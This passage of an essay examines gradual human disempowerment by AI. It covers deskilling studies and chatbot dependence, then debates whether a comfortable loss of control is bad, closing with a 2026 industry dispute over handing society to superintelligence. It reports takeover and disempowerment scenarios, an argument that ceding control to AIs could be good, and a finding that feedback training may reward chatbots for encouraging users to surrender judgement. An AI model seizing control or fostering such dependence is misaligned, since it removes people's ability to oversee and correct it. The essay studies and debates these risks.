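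Lost skills can come back too. The US Navy stopped teaching most of its officers to navigate by the stars once satellites did the job better, then revived the training in the 2010s, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. Sextants and some people who knew how to use them were still around.

Dependence on AI could be harder to reverse than any of these. Polish workers had power because the government needed ships and coal. Settlers in North America, by contrast, mostly wanted Native Americans' land and could farm it without them. Native nations have some self-government today but only a small fraction of the territory they once held. Disease and war had a great deal to do with that loss, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the claim that people do badly when the powerful don't need them.

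Outside help may also be missing. The Phoenicians helped the Greeks, the European Union helped the Baltic states, and Kirk's advisers help the people in "The Return of the Archons". If every country came to depend on AI at about the same time, there would be no outsiders to turn to. Software also doesn't grow old and die as a dictator does, which is roughly the problem on Landru's planet.

On the other hand, AI could make recovery easier than older kinds of dependence did. An AI that follows instructions could teach people to do the jobs it had taken over, whereas an oil exporter has no wish to help its customers give up oil. The AI could explain the systems it runs, write manuals for them and supervise people's first attempts to run them. Far more recorded knowledge would also survive than the Greeks had. All this assumes that people still have enough say to give the instruction, and that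 the AI's owners don't mind losing the business.

Countries can test how dependent they are before a crisis. Lithuania ran its grid alone for several hours in April 2023, nearly two years before it disconnected for good. A hospital or tax office could similarly work without AI for a day and record what broke. If the list of failures grew each year, that would be evidence that the chance of recovery was shrinking, while there was still time to hire and train people who could stop the decline.

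## Comfort, lost skills and whether a comfortable loss of control is bad

The passengers in *WALL-E* are helpless, comfortable and badly off, and the film shows all three conditions in a single image of a passenger in a hoverchair. Anyone using the film in an argument has to separate three claims: that dependence on machines weakens people, that people who have lost control of their society still live in comfort, and that their condition is bad despite the comfort. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, people might keep their skills and go hungry, or lose their skills and live so well that few would want those skills back.

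Researchers have begun to measure lost skill. Whether comfort would last is harder to study, since it depends on who holds power in an economy that doesn't exist yet. Measurement alone couldn't settle whether a comfortable life without control is bad.

### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics that examine people's bowels for growths. At the end of 2021, the clinics installed AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was installed with those done without it in the three months after.

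The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those later patients instead of 145.

That drop is worrying, but something other than AI may have caused it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the comparison was not randomised and covered only a few months in one country, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could be responsible. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, still advised against blaming AI alone. The average number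 of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed the less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

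| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after losing the AI as they had before getting it.

Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. The results may differ because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who expects help tomorrow may look less carefully today without having forgotten anything. If so, the Polish study measured a lapse of attention, which should be much easier to correct than a lost skill. But the two studies also used different AI products and measured different things, so this is a guess.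 *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a third colonoscopy study, called that study's results "a reassuring signal".

The Norwegian figures for the less experienced doctors are less reassuring than they look. These doctors' first and last phases were about seventeen months apart on average, and one would expect doctors at that stage to improve with practice. The trial had no comparison group that practised without AI over the same period, so it can't show whether the AI held them back.

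Even if the Polish drop is real and AI caused it, it is far less severe than the helplessness of the passengers on the Axiom. The doctors got worse at one part of one examination, which they could all still do. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points, so a clinic that never switched its AI off might well find more adenomas than it did before AI. For a whole society to become enfeebled, the same decline would have to happen in most skills at once and last until the people who could teach them had retired.

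### Students and chatbot users

A decline on that scale would probably come more from young people never learning what their parents knew than from veterans forgetting it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied how chatbots affect learning in a controlled experiment, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gave hints but held back the answers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The chatbot that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and avoided most of the harm.

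The experiment covered a small part of the curriculum in one subject, so it can't show what ten years of schooling with a chatbot would do. It does suggest that the damage depends heavily on how the tool behaves, which schools and companies can change. Claims about students in general are much less precise. In *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, Landymore (2026) reports that experts see signs of "cognitive surrender", or letting an AI tool think for you, but doesn't say how common it is.

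People can also hand over judgements that they are able to make themselves. *Who's in Charge?* looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Software rated each conversation for its potential to lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

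Some users had Claude write their romantic messages through fifty or a hundred exchanges, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked its permission for everyday decisions and called it "Master". Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The paper mostly measured how a conversation could affect someone, because a single transcript rarely shows what the person did next. It doesn't treat every lost skill as a loss of power. The rates it reports are low, and they come from one company's product.

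Its most relevant finding for *WALL-E* is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Companies use such ratings in training, so they could end up making chatbots that encourage people to give up their judgement. The finding also means that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. The share of conversations with this potential in the feedback data seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who was leaving feedback.

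None of these studies measures a loss of control by society as a whole, and the only evidence on that is expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years, including the loss of human agency. The experts saw one another's reasons between rounds and could change their answers. They did not rate lost agency among the five most severe risks. Assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, the panel gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe and only five risks more than 10%. Lost agency was not one of those five, so its estimated chance was between 5% and 10%.

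The scale is poorly suited to a comfortable loss of control. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A comfortable loss of control might kill nobody and make the economy grow. It could count only as an intangible harm to a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy, and it would probably take longer than five years.

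### Would the comfort last?

In *WALL-E*, the robots on the Axiom feed and entertain people for seven centuries and get nothing in return. This makes sense in the film because the robots follow their original instructions and nobody else wants the ship's supplies. A real economy would have other uses for its land and energy. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that real resources will pass to AI systems that compete with one another, often with goals such as "make the most money". A system that supported people who contribute nothing would have fewer resources left to compete with.

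Horses are a discouraging precedent. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Many of the remaining horses probably had easier lives than those that had pulled ploughs, but there were far fewer of them. The comparison is limited because horses, unlike people, never owned farms or voted.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the automation company Mechanize, thinks ownership could keep people comfortable without work. He argued this in online comments in January 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on gradual disempowerment to a forum. He pointed out that retired people already live comfortably on savings, investments and government support. In an economy run by AI, people could likewise own land, businesses and shares, and trade these with AIs for whatever they needed.

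Pensions show that a society can look after people whose work it no longer needs. But the workers who pay for them have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and retired people vote in large numbers. An AI that did all the work would not expect to grow old and need support itself. Most people also own very little apart from their ability to work, so someone would have to give them property while they still had the influence to demand it.

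Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked whether AIs would earn a better return on capital than people and eventually own all of it. People could narrow the gap in returns by hiring AIs to invest for them, but they would still have to spend part of their income on living, while an AI could reinvest nearly everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start with 90 of the world's 100 units of capital, and that their capital grows by 2% a year after spending while capital that AIs control grows by 8%.

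| Years | People's capital | AIs' capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 242 | 469 | 34% |
| 100 | 652 | 21,998 | 3% |

Turner is right that people's share shrinks towards nothing, but Barnett is also right that they needn't become poorer, since in this example they end up with seven times what they started with. The example so far shows only relative disempowerment.

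It becomes absolute if the things people need get expensive enough. Total capital in the example grows about 226-fold. If the price of land grew equally fast, people's capital would buy

7.24 ÷ 226.5 ≈ 3.2%

as much land as it did at the start. People who already owned their homes would be safe, provided nobody could tax the homes away or seize them. A guarantee of comfort would therefore have to cover land, food and energy directly, or rise with their prices. A fixed monthly payment could fail even if the government never missed one.

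Property is worth having only if something enforces people's ownership of it. Barnett responded to this worry by arguing that each of us is already hopelessly weak compared with everyone else put together, but that most people don't live in fear of their neighbours, because the law protects them. Turner asked in return whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

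Barnett's comparison leaves out why the law protects individuals. Most people support that protection partly because they could be the next to need it, and powerful AIs might not need protection from anything that people do. They might still want courts to settle disputes among themselves, and a court that let one of them rob humans could make the others worry about their own property. That is a reason for hope, but settlers in North America took Native land even though they had property law.

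*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* is bleaker. It argues that whoever controls artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat the army and ignore the legislature, so democracy would survive only "by the grace of" that person or group. This assumes that one party gets far ahead of all the others. If several rivals had comparable systems, a promise to the public would be easier to enforce.

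Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Elon Musk expects superintelligence to make the human race "like pet Labradors". Most Labradors live pleasantly enough, but their comfort depends on their owners' goodwill, and they have no way to make their owners keep treating them well.

### If it did last

Barnett argues that peaceful disempowerment might be good as well as comfortable. His main example is the aristocracy, which lost its dominance because of the Industrial Revolution. Hardly anyone now regrets this. Aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing and some of them profited from industry. Millions of other people, whose lives mattered just as much, also gained.

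He thinks AIs may matter morally too. We want children to grow up, become independent and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and legally, and he would want the same for AIs capable of it. He finds the line between biological and silicon minds fairly arbitrary. Whether a being can feel seems far more important to him, and AIs might turn out to be able to feel too.

He has a point about relative power. Having a small share of the world's wealth doesn't in itself make anyone suffer. Iceland has fewer than half a million people, no army and very little influence in world affairs, yet Icelanders govern their own country and live well. If humanity ended up like Iceland in a world of much richer machines, it would be hard to call that a catastrophe.

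The analogy with the aristocracy supports less than Barnett wants, though. English lords lost their dominance but remained citizens with a say in government, and many kept seats in Parliament for generations. Their history is a reason for humans to share power with AIs, if AIs deserve it, but not to give it all up. Parents also usually stay in charge of their own lives after their children grow up.

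The benefit to AIs is also uncertain. The people who gained from the decline of the aristocracy could certainly feel pleasure and pain. If AIs feel nothing, the wealth and power that people gave up would go to beings that can't enjoy them. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether AIs can feel, and an irreversible decision shouldn't depend on a guess. Barnett could answer that refusing AIs any power also depends on a guess, and might wrong an enormous number of them. That is a good reason to study whether AIs can feel before anyone gives up control for good.

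*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) rejects giving up control for comfort, even when the AI is entirely benevolent. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and places everyone under something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't. Krook calls the resulting loss of autonomy a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate".

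To support this, Krook recalls that slaveholders in the American South defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy. This avoids the question of whether real contentment would make up for the loss of freedom, and it rests on a psychological claim that may be wrong. Slavery would have been indefensible even if slaves had been happy, and Krook needs that principle instead. The comparison is also strained because slaves suffered violence and forced labour, whereas the Axiom's passengers have servants.

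The conservatorship is a better comparison, and it helps answer people who think refusing a wiser machine would be irrational. Courts appoint guardians for adults who can't manage their own affairs, but not merely because somebody cleverer is available. People evidently think adults are entitled to make some of their own mistakes. A judge can also end a conservatorship, whereas a world run by one superintelligence might have nobody with the power to end its control.

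Whether a comfortable loss of control is bad depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers have long disagreed about. If only feelings count, a contented passenger has lost nothing. If a good life means getting what one wants, the answer depends on the passenger's wants, which the ship has been shaping since birth. If it is good in itself for people to run their own lives, comfort can make up for only part of the loss.

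Consent only partly justifies handing control to machines. An adult who knows the facts can choose to let a machine run her life, but if the arrangement is permanent, her grandchildren will never get to choose. So even someone who sees nothing wrong with comfortable dependence has a reason to object to making it irreversible.

### The capacity to care

Rousse instead sees the harm in the loss of people's capacity to care about anything. On this account, caring is a set of skills that people keep only by using them, so a machine that removes every difficulty can harm its users even if they remain free and well informed.

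Rousse describes four of these skills. The first is receptivity, or openness to being struck by something one wasn't looking for, as when people fall in love. A machine that offers everyone options matched to their tastes leaves less room for it. The second is putting a vague unease into words. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women recognise and organise against something they had been putting up with at work, and Rousse worries that people who let AI draft their opinions will lose the habit of working out what bothers them. The third is committing to a person or a project with no guarantee that it will turn out well. The fourth is coordinating with others by making requests, keeping promises and repairing trust after somebody breaks a promise.

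This account explains better than Krook's why comfort itself could be harmful. It also fits some people's reactions to today's AI. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who had Claude improve on the record speedrun of a video game. The friend had never speedrun the game, but had a new world record within a couple of days. Nobody was obviously worse off, but Zhou counts this among several experiences that left the same bad feeling.

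But Rousse offers no measurements, and the effect could run the other way. Someone with no job might have more time for children, friends and a choir, all of which need the four skills. Rousse also concedes that caring isn't always admirable, pointing out that drug cartels care about their business. The proposal is useful because researchers could look for the effect it describes, by following people who let AI write their difficult messages and checking whether they get worse at having difficult conversations.

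### How the films decide it

Stories about comfortable dependence rarely leave the audience to judge whether it is bad. *WALL-E* makes the passengers childlike. They drink their meals from cups and change the colour of their suits when the ship announces that blue is the new red. Hardly anyone in the audience would want to be like that, so the film needs no argument that the passengers are badly off. But childishness is a separate problem from dependence. A retired judge who reads Greek, sees her friends and has no idea how the power station works is also dependent, and a film about her would divide audiences much more.

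The other common device is to make contented people secretly unfree. Landru controls the minds of his placid citizens, and Vaal forbids the villagers in its garden to touch one another. In *WALL-E*, the passengers don't know about the order that keeps them from going home. These are good reasons to object, but they would apply equally to a human king, and they don't show that a comfortable life under an honest machine would be bad. The stories discredit the contentment so that nobody has to weigh it, as Krook does with the happy slave.

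These stories lack a capable adult who knows how the system works, could leave, and prefers to stay. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels have many such characters, which may be why readers disagree about whether the Culture is a utopia.

One scene in *WALL-E* does bear on Rousse's theory. The robot accidentally turns off the screen in front of a passenger named Mary, who looks up, sees the stars, and discovers that the ship has a swimming pool. The scene illustrates receptivity well, and shows how constant entertainment can suppress it. But Mary recovers her receptivity in seconds, after a lifetime in the chair, and soon makes a friend. If caring is a skill that fades without practice, this should have been much harder for her.

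### The argument of November 2026

For decades, people who described a comfortable loss of control usually meant it as a warning. By the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing about whether to choose it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes the people in such a future as "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation" whose direction they no longer decide, which resembles life aboard the Axiom, the spaceship in *WALL-E*. She asks what democracy would mean in that future, and when most of humanity would get to agree to it.

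Some people in the industry expect this outcome without liking it. One employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explains that people agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He urged his lecture audience to reject the consensus, and a version of the lecture was published in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

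The dispute became a public quarrel on 25 November, when Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Mills also quoted him as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

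Executives at rival companies had been speaking against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day. Castro's Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), quotes him as saying that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies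 wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei's main defence was that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is sound, since the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go and voters can still ban the car. His remark about life-critical cases fits this distinction fairly well.

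One of the older passages that Mills cites is harder to classify as a task, because it describes AI deciding who gets what, which is a large part of governing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". He offered this as one possibility among others and said the AI's decisions could derive from human values, so the passage doesn't show that he favours handing over society to AI. Williams thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei does favour this, based on his writing and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

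Distinguishing tasks from governing also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which happens one task at a time. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, The Straits Times reports. Writing code is a task, but some of that code helps to build the next Claude, and Amodei warned that AI may need limits on how far it improves itself. Meta and OpenAI are automating similar work, so the executives who criticised a handover face the same problem.

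None of the AI companies in the quarrel has explained in much detail how people would stay in charge of machines better than them at nearly everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies know the public doesn't want a handover but "do not have a better solution". He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI, and none of the companies in the quarrel has proposed it.
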